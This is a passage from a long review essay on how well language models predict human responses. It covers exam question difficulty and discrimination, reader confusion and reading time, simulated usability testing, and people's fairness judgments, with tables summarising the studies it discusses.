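| Word problems | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.617 |
| Average | 0.486 | 0.672 | 0.730 |

Plain ratings are weak partly because they are coarse. The models had to answer with one decimal place, so many tasks received the same rating. To refine the ratings, the researchers averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and showed the model two example tasks with known results. With both refinements, ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek were nearly as good as their comparisons, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Qwen's comparisons were still clearly better than its ratings.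 Neither refinement made much difference to the comparisons.

The gain was smaller on medical exams. Xiong and colleagues had six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judge the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam and the physician assistant exam. Comparisons beat ratings in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best model, Gemma 4, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on the medical licensing exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the physician assistant exam.

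Gemma 4 chose the harder of two medical licensing questions only 64% of the time, but more than 80% of the time when the questions were furthest apart in difficulty. On 17% of the pairs, it chose a different question when Xiong and colleagues reversed the order, and they counted these pairs as ties.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of questions, so comparing all 667 medical licensing questions with one another would take more than 222,000 comparisons. But most models achieved about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons barely helped when a model judged difficulty poorly. Gemma 3's correlation on the physician assistant exam stayed at about 0.06 whether each question had five comparisons or forty.

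Comparisons alone cannot show how many students will pass. Adding the same amount to every difficulty in the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't change its predictions, so a set of very easy questions can produce the same scale as a set of very hard ones. To determine how hard the questions are overall, an exam board would have to include some with known results.

### How sure a model is of its answer

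As the Groningen study suggested, a model's uncertainty about its own answers is another clue to difficulty. Suppose that a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and those of another 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. If the first option is correct both times, the model gets both questions right, but it is much less sure about the second. The margin between its top two options falls from 50 percentage points to 5. The *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 1.26 to 1.80 bits:

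entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Xiong and colleagues had 13 open models answer the medical questions. For each answer they recorded the margin, the entropy, the probability of the correct option and whether the model was right. The three probability measures had correlations with real difficulty of at most 0.33 on the medical licensing exam and 0.39 on the physician assistant exam. Whether the model was right had a correlation of at most 0.27 on either exam. As in the simulated classrooms, the strongest models were not always the most useful for predicting difficulty.

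Xiong and colleagues then combined the measures with the models' difficulty judgments and basic features such as question length. They used questions with known results to work out how much to weight each one, and tested the combinations on other questions.

| Information used | Medical licensing exam | Physician assistant exam |
|---|---|---|
| Basic features only | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| + answers | 0.379 | 0.403 |
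| + comparisons | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| + comparisons and answers | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| + comparisons, answers and ratings | 0.436 | 0.494 |
| Plain rating by Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.488 |

The best result on the medical licensing exam is well above the 2024 contest winner's 0.25. Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. Adding the answers raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be due to chance.

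Claude Opus 5 did equally well with a single rating per question and no student results, so the elaborate method is no more accurate than asking a strong current model. Nobody has tested whether comparisons would improve Claude's predictions. An exam board can, however, run open models on its own computers without sending secret questions to another company. The physician assistant results also make it less likely that memorised data explain the findings, because the question difficulties for that exam had never been public.

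### Training on students' answers

Simulated students become much more realistic when a model is trained on real students' answers. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama models on students' written answers to 49 reading questions and their solutions to 50 programming tasks. The model first learned to produce a student's answer from the question and a number for the student's ability. It then learned from pairs of real answers to the same question to prefer the one whose score was more likely for a student of a given ability.

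The trained model wrote answers to each new question as simulated students at many ability levels. A second model marked the answers, and a formula similar to the Rasch model estimated the question's difficulty from the marks. The table shows the results for the larger of the two Llama models that Scarlatos and colleagues tested. "Follows ability" is the rank correlation between the simulated students' assigned ability and their marks. "Predicts difficulty" is the rank correlation between the questions' predicted and real difficulty.

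| Version of the model | Reading: follows ability | Reading: predicts difficulty | Programming: follows ability | Programming: predicts difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| First stage | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Both stages (SMART) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Without training, the assigned ability had almost no effect on the model's answers. The second stage made the simulated students' answers match that ability much more closely, but this barely affected the difficulty predictions for reading. With so few questions, small differences between the versions are weak evidence that one is better.

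Scarlatos and colleagues also found that SMART overestimated the difficulty of questions that required more than recall, such as summarising a passage. Even its strong simulated students tended to list facts from the passage instead of summarising it, and lost marks. Sarah Quesen of WestEd, a US education research organisation, found the opposite problem in a small test on NAEP reading questions (*If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, 2026). A trained model's simulated weak students cited evidence from the text in 70% to 100% of their answers. Real students at that level often don't cite evidence, so a difficulty calculated from these answers would be too low.

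*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod and Kim, 2026) has the best result and used far more data, with 13.9 million student answers to 4,848 mathematics questions. Ormerod and Kim, who work at the College Board, which runs the SAT, divided students into 20 ability bands and trained a Qwen model to predict what share of each band would choose each option. The model therefore learned which mistakes students of different abilities make, without simulating students one at a time.

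The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with real difficulty on 730 new questions. Two other models, trained to predict difficulty directly from the text, reached 0.68 and 0.75. Many of the questions were variants of the same template, but Ormerod and Kim kept all variants of a template together, so the model had not seen close copies of the test questions. The model was much less accurate at predicting how often weak students would guess correctly, with a correlation of 0.48.

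### Reading a model's reasoning

A hard question may also make a model reason differently before it answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, had two models write out their reasoning for questions from four exams. A third model labelled each sentence as one of eight kinds of step, such as reading, planning, calculating or checking. The researchers counted how much of each kind the reasoning contained and how often one kind followed another. They then trained a program to predict difficulty from these counts and a numerical summary of the question's text.

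The program correctly labelled 73.0% of SAT mathematics questions as easy, medium or hard, compared with 69.8% for the best of the other trained models and 34.9% for GPT-5 when asked directly. The percentages suggest that the test set contained a fifth of the questions. If so, the program's lead over the best of the other trained models was seven questions in mathematics and only two in SAT reading and writing. The program explained 40% of the variation in difficulty on the Cambridge reading questions (a correlation of about 0.63), but only 12% on the medical licensing exam.

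The method's main advantage is that it suggests why a question is hard. On harder mathematics questions, the models reasoned for longer, calculated more and switched more between calculation and analysis. They spent a smaller share of their reasoning on reading, planning and checking. These patterns describe the models' reasoning, and students may struggle for other reasons.

### Telling strong students from weak ones

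Besides a question's difficulty, exam boards need to know its *discrimination*, which is how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones. Suppose that 60% of students answer each of two questions correctly. On the first, 90% of the strongest students answer correctly but only 30% of the weakest do. On the second, 60% of each group do, so the question doesn't help distinguish them. One common measure of discrimination is the correlation between answering the question correctly and the total score on the test.

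Chen and colleagues asked 42 models to predict the difficulty of 793 Cambridge reading questions. Each model made one set of predictions with no role and one each as a weak, average and strong student, for 168 sets in total. Among questions from exams at the same level, the median correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.01, and the highest was 0.17.

Using the models as test-takers worked better. A question counted as good if the models that answered it correctly also did better on the other questions. This raised the correlation to 0.23, but only because some models are better at reading tests than others. The same calculation with one model in its four roles gave an average correlation of about zero. Only 8 of the 42 models scored lowest in the role of a weak student, higher as an average one and highest as a strong one, and the average gap between weak and strong was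 about half a percentage point.

The result shows a limit of simulated students. The overall share of students who will fail is enough to predict difficulty but not discrimination, which depends on *which* students fail. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with wrong answers. The models could partly predict which wrong options would be popular (a correlation of 0.32), but could barely predict which ones would attract weak students in particular (0.09).

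The predictions could still help with a first check. When Chen and colleagues used the test-taker method to select a fifth of the questions for review, they found 41% of the questions with poor discrimination, about twice as many as a random selection would include. But about three-quarters of the selected questions did not have this problem.

### How many students is a prediction worth?

One way to judge these methods is to ask how many students an exam board would have to test to rank the questions equally well. A prediction with a correlation of r is about as accurate as a trial with this many students:

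students = r² / (1 − r²) × average of p(1 − p) / s²

Here p is the proportion of people who answer a question correctly, and s is the standard deviation of p across the exam's questions. If p averages 70% and s is 15 percentage points, the formula becomes roughly 8.3 × r² / (1 − r²). The table applies this version to the best results for each method. Its figures are rough because s differs between the real exams.

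| Method and exam | What it needs | Correlation | Equivalent number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined signals, medical exams | Several open models and results for a few hundred past questions | 0.45–0.49 | 2–3 |
| Reasoning, Cambridge reading | Models that show their reasoning and results for several hundred past questions | about 0.63 | 5–6 |
| Pairwise comparison, primary mathematics | A capable model and many comparisons, but no student data | 0.73 | 9–10 |
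| Simulated classroom, NAEP mathematics | Models that make realistic mistakes, and hundreds of answers per question | 0.75–0.82 | 11–17 |
| Training on students' answers, College Board mathematics | Millions of past answers | 0.85 | 22 |

This accuracy is enough for a test developer to put new questions in a rough order, set aside those that look far too easy or too hard, and decide which ones to try on students. An online learning platform could use the predictions as starting values and correct them as pupils answer. Pairwise comparison is the most practical choice for both uses, since it needs no past results.

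None of the methods can replace a trial for an exam with serious consequences. More than 300 students answered each of the medical licensing questions, so a prediction as informative as 22 students' answers would reduce the number of students needed for the same precision by only about 7%. A trial would also measure how well each question separates stronger students from weaker ones, which the models predict poorly, and could reveal mistakes in the questions. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that their predictions cannot replace trials, but suggest using them to supplement trial results when few students have answered. The predictions are most useful when there would otherwise be no trial, as with most classroom quizzes.

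## Can models tell what will confuse a reader or a user?

A confused reader often leaves no evidence as clear as a wrong answer on a test. Someone can finish a medical leaflet, call it clear and then take the medicine incorrectly. Researchers therefore measure confusion in several ways, and the results can conflict.

Clarity ratings, comprehension questions and people's later decisions measure different things, so a model that predicts one of them may predict the others poorly. Suppose the leaflet for a blood thinner says, "This medicine halves your risk of a stroke." Most readers would rate that sentence as clear, but some will think the medicine saves 50 people in every 100, when it actually reduces strokes from 4 in 100 people to 2. Adding those figures would help readers understand the benefit. They could still make a dangerous mistake, such as taking ibuprofen for a headache, if nobody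 had explained that the medicine slows clotting and that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely.

### Surprise and reading time

Psychologists use reading time as a sign of difficulty because people slow down at words they did not expect. A language model can put a number on how unexpected a word is, called its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

If the model gives a word a probability of one in two, the word has a surprisal of 1 bit. At one in eight it is 3 bits, and at one in 1,024 it is 10 bits. After "She spread butter on her", "toast" has a low surprisal and "laptop" a high one.

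Researchers test surprisal by first predicting how long people spend on each word from simple features, such as its length and frequency, and then checking how much adding surprisal improves the prediction. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews studies that found an improvement in eleven languages. In six English datasets with more than 2.2 million measurements, each extra bit of surprisal added about the same amount of reading time.

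Early studies found that better language models also predicted reading times better, but the trend later reversed. According to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), researchers found in 2022 that larger versions of GPT-2 predicted reading times worse than smaller ones. Oh and Schuler confirmed this in 2023 with a wider range of models.

The main reason seems to be that larger models are too good at predicting rare words. A model trained on many histories of Hungary might easily predict the name of a minor king that would slow most readers down. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a related bias in which larger models underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on small grammatical words. As with the curse of knowledge in exam ratings, a model's extra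 knowledge makes it worse at predicting how people without that knowledge will respond.

Later work supports this account and offers partial remedies. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble those based on simple counts of short word sequences. A large model's inner layers can also predict reading times better than its final output. In research reviewed in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), the shallower layers worked better for ordinary reading and the deeper ones for sentences with difficult grammar.

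Surprisal also underestimates how much some sentences slow readers down. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell, most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes how researchers can predict the delay in sentences like this one. They estimate from ordinary sentences how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then apply that figure to the harder sentences. Surprisal correctly identifies these sentences as hard, but the predicted delays are consistently too short.

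Even a perfect prediction of reading time would miss much of the confusion that matters to a writer. A reader may slow down at an unfamiliar word and understand it, or read "halves your risk" quickly and misunderstand it.

### Clear to read or easy to understand?

Traditional readability formulas estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. In *PlainMedScale*, Brocai, Papagno and Ohta (2026) tested readability measures on German and English medical texts at four levels, from manuals for doctors to plain-language pages for the public. Many measures that could separate two levels failed to separate all four. When the researchers told a language model to rewrite texts in plain language, it simplified each one, but harder originals still tended to produce harder rewrites, and not all of them reached the level that readers needed.

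In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found a model's simplified version easier to understand than the original summary in 73 of 92 judgments. But readers only gave their opinions and didn't have to answer any questions about the content.

Readers' ratings of a text may not show how well they understood it. In a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, cited in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), readers gave similar ratings to medical summaries written by people and by models, but understood the human-written ones better.

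Chan and colleagues measured how well 50 people with no medical training understood summaries of medical evidence and how highly they rated them. Each participant read three summaries that experts had written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other topics, the participant first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the chatbot then wrote a personalised summary. Participants understood the personalised summaries better and rated them higher.

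The conversation itself may have taught the participants something, so this result does not show that the model wrote clearer text than the experts. Participants also always read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped, although Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either set. Personalisation also risked introducing invented claims or reinforcing a reader's false beliefs.

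Human experts do not fully agree on what lay readers need either. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o list medical terms that might be difficult, and three medical annotators chose the ones essential to each summary's main message. On the ten studies that all three annotated, their choices overlapped by only 53%. A model could agree with one expert about what needs explaining and disagree with another.

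To test whether models can predict comprehension, researchers would have to compare a model's clarity ratings with readers' scores on questions about the same texts. Such evidence is scarce, and the result from Guo and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that the ratings would match the scores.

### Explanations that help people decide

Explanations of an AI system's decisions allow a stricter test. Suppose a system predicts that a student will fail a course and explains that the student missed 12 classes. A researcher changes the absences to 2, leaves everything else the same, and asks readers what the system will now predict. Most will say "pass". If the system still predicts "fail", the explanation misled them, however clear it sounded. To measure how much people learn about the system from an explanation, the researcher repeats this with many changes and compares readers' accuracy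 with that of people who saw no explanation.

A model could take this test in the readers' place much more cheaply, but it would be a valid substitute only if it gave the same answers as people, including the same wrong ones. If a model guessed that such systems depend mainly on past grades, it could correctly predict "fail" where human readers would go wrong, making a bad explanation look good.

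Understanding a system better does not always change what people decide. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which Martens and colleagues (2025) turned numerical explanations of an AI system's predictions into short stories. People found the stories more convincing in at least 90% of cases and understood the system's reasoning much better, but they agreed with its decisions no more or less often than before.

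Marusich and colleagues then tested how explanations affect how accurately people make decisions. They asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Every participant saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

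The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and probably also when they saw a somewhat persuasive one, but the effect faded with extremely persuasive explanations. The increase occurred both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose the AI is right in 14 of 20 cases. Without explanations, a participant follows 12 of the 14 correct predictions and rejects 3 of the 6 wrong ones, making 15 correct decisions. With explanations, the participant follows 13 correct predictions and rejects 2 wrong ones, again making 15 correct decisions. The participant now trusts the AI more but notices fewer of its mistakes.

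The share of people who did better than the AI itself was 30% among those who saw only its prediction, 31% among those given neutral explanations and 23% among those given persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. The clearest drawback of extreme persuasion was that people took longer to decide. Checking only whether the explanations were clear or convincing would not have revealed these effects.

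### Simulated users

Designers usually find the confusing parts of a website or app by watching people use it. A test with five people can cost $10,000 to $50,000, according to figures in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), which makes simulated users attractive.

In one of the simplest tests, people see a screen and say where they would click first to complete a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to repeat 12 such studies, which organisations had run with 3,431 people in total. They gave the model the same 45 tasks and images, a description of the participants and a list of the elements it could choose from. The model estimated how many people would click each element.

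GPT-4.1 identified the most popular first click in 71% of the tasks, but its distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53%. People's clicks covered an average of 9 elements per task, and GPT-4.1's covered 5.4.

Predicting the most popular click reveals little about what confuses users. Suppose 60 out of 100 people click the right menu, 25 click another menu with a similar name and 15 click a banner that is not a link. A model that predicts 95 people will click the right menu has identified the most popular click but missed the confusion caused by the similar name and the banner.

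GPT-4.1 made similar errors. It usually gave most of the clicks to a single element related in meaning to the task. It missed the clicks of people who confused similar labels, expected a banner to respond, or looked for a contact page because they could not find the information. When it simulated people one at a time, nearly all of them clicked the same element, whatever their age, education or personality. GPT-5.2 predicted the clicks no better, even with extra reasoning. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for testing with real users, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But independent studies have found similar problems.

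In a *cognitive walkthrough*, people think aloud as they try to complete tasks with an unfamiliar interface. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared ten people with 16 runs by GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two mobile apps. The people completed 88% of the tasks, GPT-4 completed all of them and Gemini completed 97%. The people ran into ten points of confusion, while all the models' runs together revealed only three.

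People often opened several menus to see what was there, and sometimes misremembered where they had seen a feature. The models had a complete record of earlier screens and chose the most likely option. In one task, users of a language-learning app had to find a lesson about food and drink that could plausibly have been in either of two places. One participant noticed both and did not know which to choose. The model also identified both, but picked one without flagging that the choice might confuse people.

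The models were more useful when the researchers also asked them to rate how confusing each screen was, just as models in exam research were better at rating difficulty than at imitating weak students. The odds that a participant had been confused were about 5.5 to 7.5 times as high on screens GPT-4 flagged as on other screens, and roughly 2 to 5 times as high on screens Gemini flagged. If 10% of unflagged screens confuse people, odds 5.5 times as high mean that about 38% of flagged screens do. The flags can therefore help a designer decide where to look first, but these odds don't show how many confusing screens the models missed. Ratings of single screens, without the walkthrough, were much less informative.

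Simulated users are also too easy to deal with in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play customers who needed help from an airline's or shop's chatbot. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, rarely seemed unsure and often adapted quietly when the chatbot made a mistake. The chatbot therefore succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models did not reliably play more realistic customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that users caused 62% of failures in conversations with people, but only 40% in simulated ones. Tests with simulated users like these therefore miss many of the misunderstandings that designers most need to find.

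### More favourable results

Some researchers report better results. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier system, SimUser, whose simulated users found 80% of the usability problems that people had found. *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, by Sharma, Phatak and colleagues at Walmart, compares 16 simulated shoppers with 150 real people who had tried the company's new "Quick Add with AI" button. Both groups worried that the button would add the wrong brand, and both confused it with ordinary search. But some simulated shoppers assumed they knew how the button worked, while real people did not. The study compared general themes and did not count the individual problems each group found.

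They argue that a few simulated users can find most problems, and rely on a standard formula by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer:

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Here L is the share of problems that one participant finds and n is the number of participants, so if L is 31%, five people should find about 84% of the problems. This holds only if each new participant has an independent chance of running into every problem. Simulated users based on the same model are likely to miss the same problems. If the model would never run into half of them, even a thousand simulated users would find at most the other half. The 16 walkthroughs that revealed only three points of confusion suggest that this happens in practice.

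### Models as usability inspectors

Designers can also ask experts to inspect an interface for violations of established principles, such as keeping labels consistent and showing users what the system is doing. Models have done this with screenshots, but the results seem contradictory. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o found only 21% of the 66 issues that three experts had found in a website about mining. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash together found 33 of the 72 issues (46%) that four experts had found in a hospital app. But Zhong and colleagues found in their inspection study that GPT-4 outperformed five experts.

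Much of the difference comes from what each study counted as the full list of issues. Guerino and Campos measured how many of the experts' issues the models found, so models got no credit for issues the experts missed. Zhong and colleagues used a wider list that included issues none of the experts had reported. The table puts all three studies on this wider basis by adding the valid new issues the models found.

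| Study | Experts found | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| Guerino and colleagues, website | 71% | 44% |
| Campos and colleagues, hospital app | 57% | 70% |
| Zhong and colleagues, first app | 57% | 73% |
| Zhong and colleagues, second app | 63% | 77% |

Models found more issues than the experts in three of the four comparisons, so they can add to an expert's review. They also raised more false alarms. Campos and colleagues rejected 17% of Gemini's reports and 18% of GPT-4o's, compared with 0% to 14% for the individual experts. Guerino and colleagues rejected 24% of GPT-4o's. Many false alarms were about things that a screenshot cannot show, such as whether a button responds after a click. Others were wrong about what was on the screen. For example, Gemini reported that two buttons were different shades of green when their colours were identical.

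Each issue on such a list is a judgment that users will have trouble, not a record that they did, so the extra issues that models find may include problems nobody would have noticed in use.

### Which confusion do models catch?

Models are best at finding faults that are visible on the screen or in the wording, such as an inconsistent layout, an unfamiliar term or a vague label. They are worse at finding problems that appear only across several screens or during use. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026), AI agents that could operate a web browser found at most 17% of the known problems with keyboard focus, the marker that shows keyboard users which part of a page is active. Models also often miss confusion caused by a person's faulty memory or mistaken expectations.

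Training is a likely cause. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) points out that AI agents that operate computers learn from data that does not explicitly model how real people behave. An agent that learns to complete tasks efficiently is unlikely to get lost the way a new user would.

The evidence is too weak to justify skipping tests with people. The walkthrough study had only ten human participants, and the inspection studies compared models with experts, not users. Several studies used models that are now old, although moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 did not improve click prediction. Simulated users also tend to find tasks easier than people do, so a designer learns little when they report no problems. A screen that a model flags as confusing is still worth checking.

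Models are therefore most useful before a test with people. A designer can use them to remove obvious faults, so that participants don't spend time on those, and to help plan the test. Researchers who tried *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates visitors to a website, thought the visitors behaved "not like real humans" but still found them helpful for improving their study designs. For the blood-thinner leaflet, a model could flag "halves your risk" as ambiguous and suggest adding the figures, but the publisher would still need to ask patients what they would take for a headache.

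## Can models predict what people will call fair?

Models and people mostly agree about what is fair in clear cases, such as when a share is obviously too small, but they agree much less in borderline cases. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the models' own verdicts. The housing office would want to know how many tenants will call its allocation fair, but researchers have rarely asked models to make that kind of prediction.

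### Five standards for a fair share

In the pirate experiment, Han and colleagues compared how people and models judged shares that met different formal standards of fairness. The pirate in the earlier example received $73 of a $236 treasure, a share that was proportional but not necessarily envy-free.

When goods cannot be divided, it may be impossible to meet these standards for everyone. If four heirs inherit one house and three teaspoons, the three who don't get the house will envy the one who does. Economists have therefore defined weaker standards. The table applies all five standards to the pirate's share, assuming that another pirate holds the diamond, the stone bust and the radio.

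| Standard | What it requires | The pirate's share ($73) |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | He values no other share above his own | Fails, because the other share is worth $101 to him |
| Envy-free up to one item | Removing one item from the other share would end his envy | Passes, because that share is worth $63 without the diamond |
| Proportional | The share is worth at least a quarter of the treasure | Passes, because a quarter is $59 |
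| Maximin | The share is worth at least as much as the worst of four piles, if he divided the treasure as evenly as possible | Passes, because his worst pile would be worth $55 |
| Proportional up to one item | One more item would bring the share up to a quarter | Passes, and even the jacket alone ($30) would pass, because adding the trophy makes $73 |

The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people, mostly in the US and Canada, each judged ten shares. Han and colleagues gave every model the same 150 sequences of shares, which produced 1,500 answers per model to compare with the human ones. Some shares met one of the five standards. Others were extreme, either slightly too small for the maximin standard or worth at least half the treasure.

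The experiment had five versions. In one, participants saw only their own share, and in the other four they saw everyone's. Some participants said whether they found their share acceptable, and others said whether they would keep it or swap it for another pirate's. Han and colleagues counted a decision to keep the share as calling it fair.

### How often models and people agreed

The table shows how often each model's answer matched the answer of the person in the same position, and how often its usual answer to a question matched the majority's.

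| Model | Matched the individual | Matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

More capable models did no better. Phi-4, a small model that anyone can download, came first, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, ranked in the middle.

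A coin toss would match 50% of the individual answers, so the models did only somewhat better than chance. Han and colleagues also compare them with a baseline that always gives the most common human answer to each question. No other set of fixed answers could match more people, but the baseline scores high partly because the 1,500 human answers are spread over 372 questions, or about four per question. If four people answered a question by tossing coins, their most common answer would still match 69% of them on average. A model that scores below the baseline therefore isn't necessarily a poor judge of people.

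A simpler rule makes a better comparison. When all the shares were visible, people called their own share acceptable 73% of the time but kept it only 31% of the time when they could swap. Someone who always answered "acceptable" to the first question and "swap" to the second would match about 71% of these answers without looking at the shares. The best model matched 67% of answers across all five versions of the experiment. The rule, like the constant guess in exam research, is chosen after seeing the answers. Still, it relies only on the fact that many people will call a share acceptable and then trade it for a better one.

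Agreement between models and people also varied widely from case to case, which the overall figures don't show. It was highest for the extreme shares, where people also agreed with one another. It was lower for shares that met only one of the weaker standards, which are the most likely to cause a dispute.

### Stricter than people

Most of the disagreement arose because the models were stricter than people. People accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard, while most models accepted far fewer and the most advanced accepted almost none. When all the shares were visible, people judged their own share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 63% for Phi-4, 30% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4's higher acceptance rate may explain its first place better than any special ability to judge fairness.

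The models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did. They behaved as if they were applying a rule, accepting nearly every share that was envy-free and rejecting nearly every one that wasn't. People's answers varied much more, even about shares that met the same standard.

People and models differed in a similar way when making swaps. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people chose it less than half the time, while every model chose it more than 80% of the time. Some people also made swaps that benefited the other pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

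Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the question largely determined which standard the models applied. When a model saw only its own share, it usually checked whether the share was worth a quarter of the treasure. When it could swap, it mostly considered its own gain, unless the division was envy-free.

A strict standard could do harm if the housing office used it. Flats cannot be divided, so there may be no envy-free way to allocate them. A model that rejects every imperfect allocation would reject some that the tenants would have accepted.

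Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 further on human answers from the experiment, but this did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but only by giving the most common answer regardless of the share. Gemma 3 became much worse at the questions about swapping. They attribute these results to the small amount of data and do not rule out that such training could work. A model like the retrained Phi-4 would be of little use to the housing office, because it would predict that most tenants will be satisfied without identifying the allocations that will provoke complaints.

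### Verdicts and predictions

None of these models had to predict anyone's answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a model misunderstands people or understands them but applies a stricter standard.

Researchers could test this by describing the pirate's position to a model, asking what percentage of people would accept the share, and comparing the reply with the real percentage. They would need many more than four people per question. Direct tests of this kind are rare. Claure, Moosa and Vázquez (2025), in *Inferring Human Fairness Judgments with Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, did ask models to infer other people's judgments. Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, instead built a program that estimates how fairly people feel treated while they work with a robot. The program captured the main trends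 in an earlier human study, but the comparison was only qualitative.

More commonly, researchers have a model role-play a real or invented person from a profile and check whether it responds as people do. This is closer to prediction, because the model has to answer as that person would rather than give its own judgment, but the result also depends on how well it can imitate the person.

### Punishing an unfair split

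Two studies used role-play to test how models respond to unfairness towards someone else. In both, one player divides 30 points with another, and an observer decides whether to punish the divider. If the observer punishes, the divider loses all their points and the observer loses part of a separate stock of 10 points. An observer who punishes probably thinks the split is unfair, but one who doesn't may think so too and be unwilling to give up the points.

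*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults play 60 rounds as the observer. The splits ranged from 15:15 to 20:10, and the cost of punishing from 0 to 9 points. Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) then each played the same rounds 1,017 times, once with the age, gender and personality scores of each participant.

People punished more as the splits became more unequal, and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people and distinguished much less between small and large unfairness. Their punishment rate jumped between an equal split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high and nearly flat up to 20:10. The cost also affected the models' decisions less, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

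The stakes may partly explain the difference. A model has no money at stake, but the people had little at stake either, since 10 points were worth only 0.1 yuan, or about one US cent. People might be less willing to punish if it cost them more, which would make the gap larger.

*Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend across ten models, most of them newer. It concludes that moderately capable models punish too much, while the most capable ones move closer to human leniency. The table shows how often each model punished.

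| Player | Rounds punished |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 33% |
| People | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 83% |

The two studies evidently used the same 1,017 people. The participants' average age, personality scores and the number classed as cooperative are identical, and three researchers worked on both studies. The human data in the second study therefore do not independently confirm the first.

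The results do not conflict either, because the difference comes from the choice of models. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and found it harsh, while the lenient models were all new to the second study. Fifty of the 60 rounds had an unfair split, so an observer who punished every unfair split and no equal one would punish in 83% of rounds. Qwen3 Instruct reached that figure and DeepSeek-R1 came close, which fits the all-or-nothing pattern that Liu and colleagues found.

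The evidence that more capable models become more like people is weak. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the difficult knowledge test that Lei and colleagues used to measure capability, but it was so lenient that it differed from people by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest on that test, yet were among the three models closest to people. With only ten models, the link between capability and leniency could be due to chance. The four harshest models also all came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the link might reflect how those companies train their models.

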